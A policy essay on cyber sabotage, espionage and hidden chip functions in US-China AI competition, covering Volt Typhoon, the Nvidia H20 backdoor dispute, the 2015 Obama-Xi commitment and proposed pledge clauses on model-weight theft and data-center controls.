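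On October 28, 2026, researchers at the telecom company Lumen described a relay network they call Silent Train, which Volt Typhoon had used for about three years. Its operators hide behind chains of hijacked routers and office equipment and can build a new chain in under two minutes, according to The Vanguard USA's *Black Lotus Labs details Volt Typhoon's Silent Train network* (2026). Lumen has notified hundreds of victims, including water and energy organizations, universities and IT firms. Two unnamed people told the news outlet Nextgov that hackers had targeted Energy Department facilities over the past year and that several utilities had dealt with problems related to Volt Typhoon.

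Lumen's findings complicate the 2024 conclusion. The group used Silent Train to steal data as well as to break in, according to Help Net Security's *Volt Typhoon targeted enterprise control planes via ever-changing "Silent Train" relay network* (2026). Most of the targets Nextgov described were government bodies, defense contractors and universities with defense ties, which are typical targets for espionage. Lumen still suspects preparation for disruption because the targets cluster in Hawaii, California and Texas, a pattern it connects with the Indo-Pacific. Most likely, the group is both spying and preparing for disruption.

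The published accounts mostly list victims by sector, so they don't show whether any of the utilities supplied an AI data center. But Alexander Fitzsimmons, the acting undersecretary of energy, said that expanding the grid to keep up with the AI race gives adversaries more to attack. He was more worried that hackers had probably already entered the IT networks of critical infrastructure and were waiting, according to *US grid grows more vulnerable to cyberattacks* (McDonnell, 2026). In May, CISA told utilities to plan for a conflict in which an enemy already has some access to their control networks. It also told them to prepare to run for weeks or months without outside connections, according to POWER's *CISA's CI Fortify Initiative Signals a Shift* (2026).

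Attackers sometimes use such access. In April 2026, U.S. agencies warned that hackers affiliated with Iran were exploiting Rockwell Automation industrial controllers and had caused disruptions at American infrastructure, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran attempting cyber attacks against U.S. critical infrastructure, officials say* (2026). Those controllers were reachable from the internet, so the attackers may have needed much less preparation than Volt Typhoon did.

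### Why the victim cannot tell

Political scientists call it a "security dilemma" when one state's efforts to protect itself frighten another, which then arms in turn. Ben Buchanan's 2017 book *The Cybersecurity Dilemma* applies the idea to hacking. His argument starts from the fact that a carefully aimed cyberattack takes a long time to prepare. A state can build a missile at home and decide later where to send it, but to build a cyber weapon against a particular power station, it usually has to get inside that station's network first. A government that merely wants the option of attacking must therefore break in during peacetime.

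Governments also break into foreign networks for defense. The NSA once got into the computers that Chinese hackers were using and identified their past victims, planned targets and tools. If China had found the NSA there, it could not easily have known that the intruder wanted to protect American networks.

Finally, Buchanan argues that any intrusion into an important network is threatening, whatever the motive, because access gained for one purpose can serve another. The attackers who wiped computers at Sony and the oil company Aramco needed no more access than a defensive intruder would have had. Two governments could each break into the other's networks for defensive reasons and each conclude that the other was about to attack.

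*Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* (2020), which Buchanan wrote with Fiona Cunningham, examines how a victim might tell spying from preparation for an attack. A burst of messages between the intruder and its hidden code could mean that an attack is near, but ordinary spying can also cause one. An intruder in industrial controls is more likely to be preparing an attack than one in an email server, though that is not certain either. Intentions can also change without leaving a trace, and there is some evidence that the hackers behind Ukraine's first blackout, in 2015, began as spies. An intruder that wanted to reassure the victim would struggle to do so, because a real attacker could send the same assurances.

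Scholars disagree about how dangerous this is. Surveys, simulations and studies of past incidents find little link between cyberattacks and escalation, and some scholars think a hidden, bloodless intrusion may even give leaders a way to avoid open war. Buchanan and Cunningham reply that the United States and China had not had a military crisis since both developed offensive cyber capabilities in the mid-2000s, so past incidents are a poor guide to what would happen in one. They conclude only that nobody can dismiss the risk. In *Cyber Warfare & Inadvertent Escalation*, Acton (2020) raises the related worry that a state might mistake espionage against its nuclear forces for an attack on them.

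The AI race could give governments another reason to fear that an intruder plans sabotage. Suppose a developer finds an intruder in its cooling controls a week before a large training run, while its government believes the rival is desperate to catch up. The intruder may have been there for years and may have been looking for something else. The government would still have to decide how to respond within days, and expelling the intruder from one network would not reveal how many others the same people had entered.

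### How American and Chinese rules classify intrusion

The U.S. government has tried to separate spying from attack in its internal rules. The White House issued Presidential Policy Directive 20 (PPD-20), *U.S. Cyber Operations Policy*, in October 2012, and its text leaked the following year. The directive defines a "cyber effect" as the manipulation, disruption, denial, degradation or destruction of computers, the information on them or the physical equipment they control. It defines "cyber collection" as entering a system without permission, while trying to stay hidden, mainly to gather intelligence, which may include information for future operations.

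PPD-20 defines an offensive operation as one "intended to enable or produce cyber effects" outside U.S. government networks. Because of the word "enable", a foothold planted to cut off a city's power was an offensive operation from the first day, even if nobody ever used it, while a foothold planted in the same network mainly to gather information was collection. A government that knows its own reasons can use this distinction to decide who must approve an operation. The distinction is of little use to the victim, because the code could be identical in both cases.

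The directive was also one-sided. It classed activity that seeks to compromise the confidentiality of computers as "malicious" unless U.S. law authorized it, so a Chinese break-in was malicious even where the NSA could do the same thing and call it collection. PPD-20 also ordered the government to identify foreign targets for possible cyberattacks, as the American privacy group EPIC (2013) pointed out, and to maintain the means to attack them. President Trump scrapped the directive in August 2018, according to *Mixed views as Trump scraps Obama order on offensive cyber actions* (Mitchell, 2018), so it is evidence of how American officials have drawn the line but no longer binds anyone.

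Article 4 of China's Counter-Espionage Law (2023) treats both intrusion and sabotage as espionage, along with cyber attack, interference and control, when a spy organization is behind them. The targets must be state bodies, organizations that handle secrets, critical information infrastructure or the like, so a private AI developer would not automatically qualify. According to the China Justice Observer, the 2023 revision added these cyber activities to the traditional forms of espionage. Its summary uses "destruction" where the translation cited here uses "sabotage".

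The statute covers what China punishes at home, not what it believes it may do abroad, but its definition of espionage could still cause trouble in a pledge. If the two governments banned sabotage and agreed that espionage could continue, an American official would take this to mean that spies may gather information but not damage or disrupt anything. A Chinese lawyer could cite the statute, which treats sabotage as a form of espionage. It would be safer for the pledge to avoid both words and describe the acts.

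International law has no agreed rule either. France's defense ministry declared in 2019 that another state's unauthorized entry into French systems may by itself violate French sovereignty. The African Union went further in 2024 and called any unauthorized access by a state to infrastructure on another state's territory unlawful. The British government has held since 2018 that sovereignty creates no separate rule for cyber operations, so an intrusion is illegal only if it amounts to something worse, such as coercive intervention. PPD-20 fell between these views. It required offensive operations to respect U.S. legal obligations on sovereignty and generally to have the consent of countries where effects were likely, with exceptions for approved military action and presidential decisions. The consent rule did not cover intelligence collection.

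### Three possible rules

A pledge could forbid all unauthorized access to the other side's AI projects. This rule is the easiest to apply, because a victim that finds an intruder doesn't have to work out what the intruder wanted. It also requires a state to give up the most. The NSA and its Chinese counterparts would have to stop hacking to follow each other's progress and rely on informants, satellites and published research. They would also lose defensive intrusions, at least those that ran through an AI company's systems. Buchanan told Sebenius (2017) that the United States had used what it learned inside Chinese hackers' networks to guide its own defenses. The rule would also forbid much of the spying that Mazarr wants to continue, and leave each side less able to check its suspicions. Both governments would probably break it at once, and they would then have little respect for the pledge's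 limits on sabotage.

At the other end, a pledge could forbid only activation, when an intruder uses its access to do damage. Intelligence services would give up nothing and military planners could go on preparing, so the victim would gain very little. Foreign hackers could stay in a power company's controls for five years without violating the pledge. It would first apply when they cut the power, probably in a crisis in which the attacker had already decided that its promises no longer mattered. The ban on altering and impairing AI projects already covers activation, so this rule would add almost nothing.

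A rule between these two would forbid access to systems that have no intelligence value. It follows the reasoning of Neuberger and Lee, and it would still allow nearly all ordinary spying, since an AI project's secrets are mostly in its research notes, code, messages and model weights. It would work against military planners, who would have to give up prepared attacks like those described in Russia's grid, and against supporters of MAIM.

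But "no intelligence value" is a poor test to write down. A data center's electricity use gives some idea of how much computing it is doing, so a spy could claim a good reason to be in the power controls. It would be better to name the systems that are off limits. The rule would also leave the developer's own computers open to spies, who could use the same access to corrupt a training run. The pledge would have to rely on the separate ban on alteration to prevent that.

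### A clause on access

The four tests show why the location of a foothold matters more than its existence.

| Act | Means | Effect | Purpose | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading an AI developer's email | Met | Not met | Not met if the aim is only to learn | Met if the intruder could also delete or alter files |
| Waiting inside a data center's cooling controls | Met | Not met | Depends on a plan the victim can't see | Met |
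| Shutting the cooling down | Met | Met | Met if the aim is to delay the project | Already used |

The test of means covers all espionage, while the test of effect applies only after the damage is done. The test of purpose is unreliable even when an official offers an explanation. On the American reading of the Geneva meeting, Volt Typhoon was meant to deter intervention over Taiwan, so a pledge that banned only intrusions meant to hold back AI would not cover it. The test of readiness comes closest to the actual complaint, but it also covers much espionage, because many intruders who can read a file can also damage it. Limiting this test to named control systems avoids most of that problem, and investigators can usually establish which machines an intruder entered more easily than why the intruder entered them.

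The pledge could then add a second sentence to its ban on alteration:

> Without the owner's consent, neither state nor anyone acting for it will enter, or keep access to, the systems that control power, cooling, water or safety for the other's AI data centers, or the networks from which staff operate those systems. Each state will end any such access it already has.

The clause includes "anyone acting for it" because governments hire hackers. In August 2026 U.S. authorities described a group working for a private company in Nanjing that had received payments from China's Ministry of State Security. The group's reported targets included power companies and the Department of Energy, according to The Whistler's *US Accuses China-Linked Hackers Of Breaching Federal, Military Networks* (2026). The clause mentions staff networks to cover the route Volt Typhoon took, since the 2024 advisory found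 Volt Typhoon mainly in office systems from which it could move toward the controls. The clause covers the utilities that serve a data center as well as the building itself, but not hidden functions in chips, which might give similar control without a break-in.

Military planners would ask for a wartime exception, which would be harder to grant for network sabotage than for a drone strike because access has to be planted in peacetime, often years ahead. An exception that began with the war would come too late to help them, and one that also covered peacetime preparation would nullify the clause.

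The earlier ban on altering data also needs a small exception. Intruders routinely delete log entries to hide their activity, as Volt Typhoon did. Because deleting logs alters the victim's data, a literal reading of the ban would forbid most hacking, including the spying that both governments intend to continue. PPD-20 counted concealment as part of collection even when it produced cyber effects. A pledge could likewise exempt changes made only to hide the copying of information, so long as the intruder stays out of the listed control systems.

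Neither government could easily confirm that the other had withdrawn. If a utility found an intruder a year after the pledge took effect, the accused state could call it a leftover that its own people had lost track of. That might be true, and the logs needed to check it would be gone. Volt Typhoon also used Silent Train to attack management software that controls many devices at once. A spy who broke into such software to read one company's traffic might find that it also gave access to a data center's cooling controls. Under this clause, the spy would have to give up that access on discovering it.

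## The Nvidia H20 dispute and tampering with chips before delivery

Someone who tampers with chips before delivery doesn't have to break into a rival's data center to control it, because the buyer installs the chips. A pledge not to alter the other side's hardware without the owner's consent might not cover such tampering, since a chip in a factory or a shipping crate may still belong to the seller, who could have agreed to the change.

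In July 2025, Chinese regulators voiced suspicions that someone abroad could track Nvidia's H20 chip and switch it off. Nvidia, the American company that designs most of the world's leading AI chips, designed the H20 as a weakened model for China to stay within U.S. export limits.

### The bill, the summons and the denial

The dispute grew out of the *Chip Security Act*, a bill against chip smuggling that Senator Tom Cotton introduced in the U.S. Congress on May 8, 2025. It gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require a location check in every advanced AI chip before export. The department also had to study further features, including "workload verification", or checking what a chip is computing, and ways to "modify the functionality" of illegally acquired chips. The bill did not explain the second phrase, but making a chip stop or slow down would fit it. The department would then have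 to require any of these features it judged appropriate.

One popular way to check a chip's location, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, uses trusted "landmark servers" at known places. A server sends the chip a signal, and the chip replies with cryptographic proof of its identity. Signals have a top speed, so the time t between question and answer limits the distance d to the chip:

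d ≤ vt / 2,

where v is the speed of the signal, about 200,000 kilometers per second in optical fiber. Suppose a chip is supposed to be in Malaysia and the landmark server is in Singapore. A reply within 10 milliseconds puts the chip less than 1,000 kilometers away, which rules out China. A reply from Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometers away, would take at least 26 milliseconds. A slow reply proves less, because a congested network can also cause one. This check shows roughly where a chip is. It does not show what the chip is computing, and it cannot turn the chip off.

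On July 21 China's Ministry of State Security warned that foreign manufacturers might build backdoors (hidden ways to enter or control a device) into their chips. Two days later the White House published an AI plan that recommended exploring location checks. On July 31 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia and told it to explain the "vulnerabilities and backdoors" in the H20 and submit documents.

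The regulator's notice, translated in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025), gave two grounds for the summons: American lawmakers had called for tracking features in exported chips, and unnamed American AI experts had "revealed" that Nvidia's tracking and remote shutdown technologies were mature. In this translation, the chips "have been exposed" as having serious security problems. The English text from the state news agency Xinhua, in Yicai's *China's Cyberspace Watchdog Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Security Risks* (2025), uses "alleged" instead.

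"Alleged" is the better word because the notice mentions no test of an H20. A bill that Congress had not passed could not have changed chips already on sale, and the fact that a technology is mature does not show that the H20 contains it.

Nvidia denied the charge the same day. About a week later it published a longer denial, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, in English and Chinese, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs*. The post was also aimed at people in Washington who wanted to require kill switches (features for disabling a chip remotely). Nvidia argued that hackers would find and use any such switch. It cited the Clipper chip, a 1993 NSA encryption device with built-in government access, in which researchers soon found serious flaws.

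Nvidia is vouching for its own product, though it has a strong commercial reason not to plant backdoors, since the discovery of one could ruin its business abroad. But backdoors can also be added after a product leaves the manufacturer. NSA documents published in 2014 describe agency staff intercepting network equipment on its way to customers, installing hidden access and sending it on. A manufacturer could honestly deny a backdoor added this way because it might not know about it.

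### Notices to Chinese buyers and trackers in the crates

Beijing acted without waiting for proof. Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025) reported on August 12 that authorities had spent several weeks sending companies notices that discouraged them from using the H20, most strongly for government or national security work. They could have gone further, as the same regulator did in 2023 when it failed the American memory-chip maker Micron in a security review and some operators of critical infrastructure had to remove its products.

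China also had reasons unrelated to backdoors to discourage the H20. The security ministry's warning recommended Chinese chips for sensitive posts. The H20 was less welcome because U.S. officials had just publicly described it as a mediocre chip whose sale would help hold back Huawei, Nvidia's main Chinese competitor.

A day after the Bloomberg report, Reuters reported that U.S. authorities had secretly put location trackers in some shipments of AI chips. Its sources were unnamed, and two of them had direct knowledge of the practice, according to The Nation's *US embeds trackers in AI chip shipments to catch diversions to China* (2025). *US Reportedly Hid Trackers in Shipments to Monitor AI Chips* (Crouse, 2025) reports that the trackers were in the packaging and sometimes inside servers made by Dell and Super Micro. According to The American Bazaar, some sources did not know who had placed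 the trackers but guessed that it was the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, perhaps with help from the FBI or Homeland Security investigators. American law enforcement has used location trackers this way for decades, though their use in chip shipments is relatively new (Fortune, 2025).

If the report is right, U.S. agencies were adding hidden devices to computer equipment before it reached the buyer, which makes the security ministry's general warning more plausible. But the report does not support the charge about the H20. A tracker in a crate or a server is not part of the chip and cannot disable it. The investigators were also looking for chips that nobody could legally send to China, while Nvidia had permission to sell the H20 there.

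### Where the rules stand in late 2026

The House Foreign Affairs Committee later approved a revised version of the Chip Security Act by 42 votes to 0 on March 26, 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act*. This milder version did not require location tracking or remote shut-off, as ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* reported.

Its sponsor, Bill Huizenga, offered a fuller version in June as an amendment to the annual defense bill. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) would let exporters show that their chips had not been diverted through methods including on-site audits, sworn inventories and signals to a landmark server. It leaves out the studies of workload verification and modified functionality. It also states that it does not direct the Commerce Department to require a kill switch, a "geofencing" feature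 that stops a chip from working outside a permitted area, or physical changes to hardware for location checks.

The amendment does not "direct" the department to require kill switches, but a Chinese lawyer would notice that it does not forbid them either. It also leaves the department's other export-control powers intact.

The measure would require exported AI chips to have a location-tracking or inventory-monitoring mechanism, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*. In November the White House discussed it with lawmakers without endorsing it, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). On December 3 the last key senator agreed to include it in the final defense bill. Congress has not yet passed the bill, but it has passed a defense bill every year for half a century.

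Nvidia has moved faster than Congress. In December 2025 it introduced optional monitoring software that can show where each chip is but cannot disable it, according to TechSpot. In November 2026 Nvidia reportedly began requiring Southeast Asian cloud companies to enroll if they want official partner status, which brings preferred access to chips (Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*). On November 30 it said it would require the software, now called Fleet Intelligence, for all "neoclouds" (companies that mainly rent out AI chips) outside the United States.

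Reuters reported in November 2025, again citing unnamed sources, that Beijing had told state-funded data centers to use only domestic AI chips. Eastland reports that Nvidia has stopped selling the H200, the most advanced chip U.S. licenses allowed it to sell in China, and has told investors to expect no revenue from the country. Nvidia still earned $2.4 billion there from less advanced chips in the three months to October, so Chinese buyers have not stopped buying from Nvidia altogether.

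### What "backdoor" can mean

In the H20 dispute, people use one word for quite different features. A location check that the seller discloses enforces a condition of sale. The seller learns something the buyer might prefer to keep private, but the check is not espionage because the buyer has been told about it. A hidden tracker in a crate is closer to spying, even if a court has approved it and the aim is to catch smugglers.

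A disclosed remote shut-off can also enforce a condition of sale. Some American lenders fit cars with a device that stops the engine from starting if the borrower misses payments, and the borrower signs a form agreeing to it. In its post, Nvidia compares a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the customer's parking brake, and calls the idea absurd. Whoever controls a shut-off in an AI chip can use it against honest customers as easily as against smugglers. If a rival government controls it, the buyer has agreed to let that government stop the buyer's work at any time.

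A hidden shut-off in a chip is preparation for sabotage. It has the same use as access planted in a power company's network, but it does not rely on stolen passwords that must be renewed. It does not enforce a condition of sale, because the buyer never agreed to one, and it does not deter smugglers, because they do not know about it.

A hidden fault that lowers a chip's performance is sabotage from the first day of use. The H20 is also slower than it could have been, but Nvidia disclosed this, so customers could read the specifications and decide whether to buy it. A chip that secretly fell short of its specifications would waste the buyer's money and time. One that occasionally returned wrong numbers could spoil a training run, much as fast16 falsified simulations.

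Such a fault could be very hard to find. In 2013 Georg Becker and colleagues showed that a saboteur could weaken a chip's random-number generator by changing the chemical treatment of a few transistors, without adding any circuitry. The altered design passed its self-tests, and the change would not show under ordinary optical inspection, so a buyer cannot rule out tampering by comparing a chip with its blueprint under a microscope. The experiment targeted encryption and does not prove that anyone could quietly ruin AI training in this way.

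### Israel's exploding pagers

On September 17, 2024, thousands of pagers belonging to members of Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed group, exploded within minutes of one another. Handheld radios exploded the next day. Lebanon's health ministry counted at least 37 dead and about 3,000 wounded that week, including children and other bystanders. Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, acknowledged two months later that he had approved the pager attack.

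The pagers carried the brand of a Taiwanese company, Gold Apollo, which said it had only licensed its name. Israeli agents had hidden explosive inside the battery packs and arranged for Hezbollah to buy the pagers through what looked like an ordinary sale. The pagers worked normally until Israel sent the signal to detonate them. According to The Washington Post, Israeli officials believed that Hezbollah had taken some apart and perhaps X-rayed them without finding the explosive.

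The radios are more relevant to a pledge on AI. The Post reported that Israel began getting them into Lebanon in 2015, fitted with both explosives and a hidden means of eavesdropping, and for nine years used them only to listen. Anyone judging the radios by their use before September 2024 would have called them espionage, even though they already contained the explosives.

The comparison with AI chips has limits. Israel was fighting Hezbollah and didn't need to keep it as a customer. A government that used Nvidia's chips to sabotage a buyer would probably succeed once, and then foreign customers would look for another supplier. This is a good reason to doubt that Washington would do it over a small matter. The loss of customers is less likely to deter a government that believes its rival is months from superintelligence.

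### What governments have already said about hidden functions

Governments had agreed on a principle against such devices long before the pagers exploded. In a 2015 report, a United Nations group of experts from 20 countries, including the United States, China and Israel, listed voluntary norms for state behavior in cyberspace. One norm is that states should take "reasonable steps" to protect the integrity of the supply chain, so that users can trust the products they buy, and should seek to prevent the use of "harmful hidden functions". The General Assembly endorsed the report that year, and in 2021 a second expert group suggested that governments prohibit the introduction of such functions.

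The phrase is useful to a drafter because it covers only functions that are both harmful and hidden. A secret shut-off or a secret fault clearly meets both conditions. A disclosed shut-off does not, because it isn't hidden, and a secret tracker is a disputable case because people can argue about whether it does harm. But the norm is weak because it is not binding, asks states only to "seek to prevent" these functions, and was written with peacetime in mind.

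China's own Global Initiative on Data Security, which Foreign Minister Wang Yi announced in September 2020, says that technology companies should not install backdoors in their products to obtain users' data illegally or to control or manipulate users' systems. At the time, Washington was urging allies to keep Huawei out of their telephone networks over similar fears. Beijing would find it awkward to reject a ban on hidden shut-offs after proposing this initiative.

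But the initiative puts the duty not to install backdoors on companies, while a pledge has to bind governments, including their intelligence services. It also uses the word "illegally" without specifying whose law applies. If Congress required a tracking feature, an American company that installed it would be obeying US law, even if Chinese law prohibited it.

### Chips that would verify an AI agreement

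The same hardware could serve a purpose that both governments endorse. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to halt dangerous AI work. Members would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and monitor those between 10²² and 10²⁴. To check compliance, the coalition would find existing AI chips, track new ones and monitor what they do. Nobody could keep chips equivalent to more than 16 Nvidia H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site.

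At first, inspectors would need continuing physical access to the chips. Scher and colleagues want the coalition to develop tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chips that could detect whether a chip is training a new model or running an existing one. This would reduce inspections and allow more harmless uses.

A Chinese data center would then run on chips containing a part that reports on the center's work and that its engineers cannot remove. If an American company designed the part, those engineers would have trouble telling it from the backdoor their regulator alleged in 2025. China would have known about this part and agreed to it, which is a real difference but not quite enough to remove the difficulty.

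The supplier chooses what to disclose, so a buyer who is told that a circuit reports how the chip is being used may still not know whether it does anything else. The circuit would be a good place to hide a shut-off, because the buyer expects to find it there and has promised not to tamper with it. Each side would need its own experts to examine the design and test chips picked at random from ordinary deliveries, and even then Becker's result suggests that some doubt would remain.

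A signed agreement also doesn't settle the question of consent. In its post, Nvidia defends optional software "controlled by the user", which describes Fleet Intelligence less well now that some customers must install it. In *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026), an executive at a company that sells Nvidia systems in Malaysia says that if promising to use the tool helped his customers get approval for chips, "by all means, we're going to do it." He is consenting, since he could refuse and buy something else, but he has few good alternatives. A private company's consent may not satisfy its government either, as the Chinese notices about the H20 showed. A buyer also agrees to a chip as it is on the day of sale, but a later software update can change what it does.

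The most serious difficulty is who controls the shut-off. If both governments knew about and agreed to a shut-off in every chip, but only Washington could operate it, China would be relying on American goodwill for as long as it used the chips. It would probably refuse to sign, and if it did sign, it would start replacing the chips. A mechanism that only reports is much easier to accept. If the parties want chips that block forbidden jobs, the design could require both governments to approve any shutdown or any change to what counts as forbidden. A cheating government would never approve the shutdown of its own chips, as some supporters of a halt might object, but the other side would still have the report of the cheating and could respond openly.

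### The four tests and a clause on supplied equipment

| Feature | Means | Effect | Purpose | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosed location check | Not met if the buyer agreed | Not met | Disputed, because it enforces limits on chip sales | Not met |
| Hidden tracker in a shipment | Met | Not met | Disputed for the same reason | Not met |
| Disclosed remote shut-off | Not met if the buyer agreed | Not met until used | Depends on whose chips are shut off | Met |
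| Hidden shut-off | Met | Not met until used | Met if the target is a rival's AI project | Met |
| Hidden fault | Met | Met | Met if the target is a rival's AI project | Already in use |

Disclosure and consent change the result of the test of means but not the test of readiness, so the disclosed shut-off is the hardest row to settle. The test of readiness also covers too much if drafters read it broadly. Nvidia can send its customers software updates, and a harmful update could disable a chip that has no kill switch. A pledge that banned every way of doing damage later would therefore ban most modern electronics. It is better to ban features built to do damage and leave harmful updates to the existing ban on altering the other side's hardware and software.

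A third sentence for the pledge could read:

> When chips, equipment or software are bound for one state's AI projects, the other state will not add, or have anyone else add, any feature for disabling them, slowing them or corrupting their results. Such a feature is allowed only if the supplier has told the buyer what it does and who controls it, the buyer has agreed, and neither state can operate it alone.

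The sentence would rule out the backdoor that China alleged. It would permit the location checks now before Congress and the reporting chips that Scher and colleagues want, because neither can disable anything. It would also permit hidden trackers, which the two governments would have to handle like other espionage. The H20's openly reduced speed would be allowed because it is part of the product Nvidia offered, rather than something added to spoil it.

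Smuggled chips would still cause disputes. U.S. authorities believe that billions of dollars' worth of restricted chips have reached Chinese buyers, according to the Tom's Hardware report on tracking. Suppose Washington requires a shut-off in chips sold to Malaysia, and the Malaysian buyer agrees, but the chips end up in a Chinese laboratory. This sentence does not apply to them because they were never bound for China. The ban on impairing the other side's hardware without the owner's consent might apply, but American officials would say that a laboratory that bought smuggled chips does not own them. If the pledge exempted smuggled chips, Washington could stop a large Chinese training run halfway through and call it customs enforcement. The pledge should therefore say that it protects chips in use at an AI project however they got there. The United States could still prosecute the smugglers,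 fine the companies that helped them and refuse to sell them more.

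## The 2015 Obama-Xi commitment and the theft of model weights

A ban on altering or damaging a rival's AI projects does not cover the theft of model weights. The closest precedent for banning such theft is a promise about hackers who steal business secrets, which U.S. President Barack Obama and Chinese President Xi Jinping made in Washington on September 25, 2015.

### What the two presidents promised

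Obama had threatened sanctions beforehand. Nine days before the announcement, he called Chinese theft of trade secrets "an act of aggression that has to stop", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Chinese President Xi's September 2015 State Visit*. In May 2014, when the Justice Department charged five Chinese officers with economic espionage, his attorney general, Eric Holder, spoke of nations that seek to "illegally sabotage American companies", in remarks reprinted in FireEye's *Redline Drawn* (2016). A U.S. negotiator who wanted a narrow definition of sabotage would have to explain why Holder used the word for economic espionage.

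According to the White House's *FACT SHEET* (2015), the United States and China agreed that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property", including trade secrets and other confidential business information, with the intent of giving companies or commercial sectors a competitive advantage.

The commitment covers private hackers only if a government knowingly supports them. It does not cover an employee bribed to carry documents out of the building, because that theft is not cyber-enabled. Because of the wording about intent, a government may still hack a missile maker to learn how its missiles work. The fact sheet never mentions spying for national security, which stays permitted because the promise does not cover it. That suited the United States, whose officials had long said that it spied for security and did not give foreign trade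 secrets to American companies.

The two governments also agreed to a hotline and to twice-yearly ministerial talks, which would review how quickly and how well each side answered the other's requests for help with malicious cyber activity. But the fact sheet named nobody to judge whether the theft had stopped. China had publicly denied being behind such hacking, so it could promise to refrain without admitting anything. The Los Angeles Times (2015) reported that Obama asked at the press conference whether action would follow the words.

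### Whether the hacking stopped

FireEye, an American network security company, tried to find out nine months later. It reviewed the activity of 72 groups that it suspected of operating from China or supporting Chinese state interests, and counted 262 break-ins between early 2013 and mid-2016. Of these, 182 were at American organizations and the rest were in 25 other countries. The data came from FireEye's own customers and investigations, so the count misses victims who never noticed or who hired someone else. FireEye also counted any successful remote entry into a network as a break-in, even if the hackers took nothing, while the presidents had promised only to stop theft.

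The number of break-ins did fall steeply. Dark Reading's *China Still Successfully Hacking US, But Less* gives more than 70 for April 2014, 40 for July 2015 and fewer than five for May 2016. By those figures, nearly half of the fall came before the two presidents met. The monthly figures seem to count break-ins under way rather than new ones, since the total for the whole period was only 262. The May 2016 figure is probably too low, because victims often take months to notice an intruder and FireEye published its report in June 2016.

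Reuters' *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016) took the numbers as a sign that China was keeping its promise. FireEye was more cautious and treated the agreement as one event among several. Xi was bringing military hacking under central control and cracking down on officials who used state resources for their own ends. Security companies had been publicly exposing Chinese operations since 2013. The United States had charged the five officers in May 2014, and the decline began around the middle of that year. The timing suggests that fear of punishment mattered more than the promise, though Xi's reforms were also under way by then. If he already wanted fewer freelance hackers, he may have given up little by making the promise.

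Some hackers may have changed targets, and others may have become harder to catch. According to a story carried by NDTV, a researcher at the Russian security company Kaspersky described a flurry of spying from late 2015 on Russian government agencies and technology firms, and on targets in India, Japan and South Korea. He said the groups used tools that depend on Chinese characters.

Thirteen of the groups kept breaking into companies in the United States, Europe and Japan after the agreement. Three of them got into four firms in the semiconductor business in April and May 2016, but FireEye saw no data leave. Another group gathered files on navigational software at an American technology company, probably to send them out. Navigational software can guide a delivery van or a missile, and FireEye admitted that it could not classify such cases without knowing who would use the data. Taking the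 files could therefore have broken the agreement or been allowed under it.

American officials later concluded that the theft had resumed. In December 2018 the Justice Department charged two Chinese men, who it said worked with the Ministry of State Security, over hacking that had continued into that year. It said the hacking violated China's commitment. Beijing denied taking part in or supporting any theft of business secrets. *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* (2026), from the Washington research organization CNAS, refers in passing to China's "poor record" of complying with the 2015 deal. The evidence doesn't show whether the promise worked for two or three years or made no difference.

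### Why the 2015 wording does not fit model weights

The weights of a leading AI model are a trade secret, perhaps their developer's most valuable. They are also a military asset, because the same model can draft advertisements or search for flaws in the software that runs a power grid. Navigational software was a borderline case under the 2015 commitment, but every theft of weights is one, because no one can tell from the copy what the thief wants it for.

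Suppose Chinese intelligence officers hack an American developer, copy its best model and give it to a Chinese company to sell. That would violate the 2015 commitment, but stealing the model for the army would not. If the army used the model for a year and then lent it to a company, the Chinese government could say that it had only national security in mind at the time of the theft. The army might not even have to lend the model. It could let the company train on the model's answers while keeping the stolen file in a government building.

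The term "cyber-enabled" is also a problem because it would not clearly cover secrets obtained by coercing an employee. To show that firewalls are not enough, Hendrycks and colleagues give the example of a researcher at an American AI company who visits an adversarial country and cannot leave until he has told officials about confidential research. Officials could force an employee to give up passwords or a copy of the weights in the same way.

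### Whether stealing weights is sabotage

The MAIM ladder groups the theft of model weights with covert sabotage, although the theft looks like espionage because the owner keeps a working copy. Two reasons seem plausible, though Hendrycks and colleagues give neither.

The first is that theft can wipe out the owner's lead. Suppose a rival is ten months behind and steals a model that the owner finished three months ago. The rival is now three months behind and has saved seven months of work, along with the cost of the training run. This is a serious loss, but the owner's project continues at the same pace. The first Soviet atomic bomb closely followed an American design that Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the American project, had passed to Moscow. The United States lost a lead, and people call Fuchs a spy rather than a saboteur. A rival that caught up through its own research would erase the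 same lead without doing anything wrong.

Theft is also an odd fit for MAIM, which is meant to stop dangerous AI projects, because stealing the weights doesn't stop the project and leaves two states with the model instead of one. Elsewhere in the paper, Hendrycks and colleagues do not seem very troubled by this outcome. They advise superpowers not to try to be the only ones with capable AI, and think that the public release of weights that could help terrorists build weapons of mass destruction may be a far greater threat than theft by a rival superpower. However, a state that stole such weights and guarded them poorly could cause that kind of release.

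Second, a thief can study the model for weaknesses. With the weights, the thief can run the model unobserved, as often as it likes, and calculate which small changes to an input will push the model toward a wrong answer. If the owner's army relies on the model, the thief has taken a step toward sabotage.

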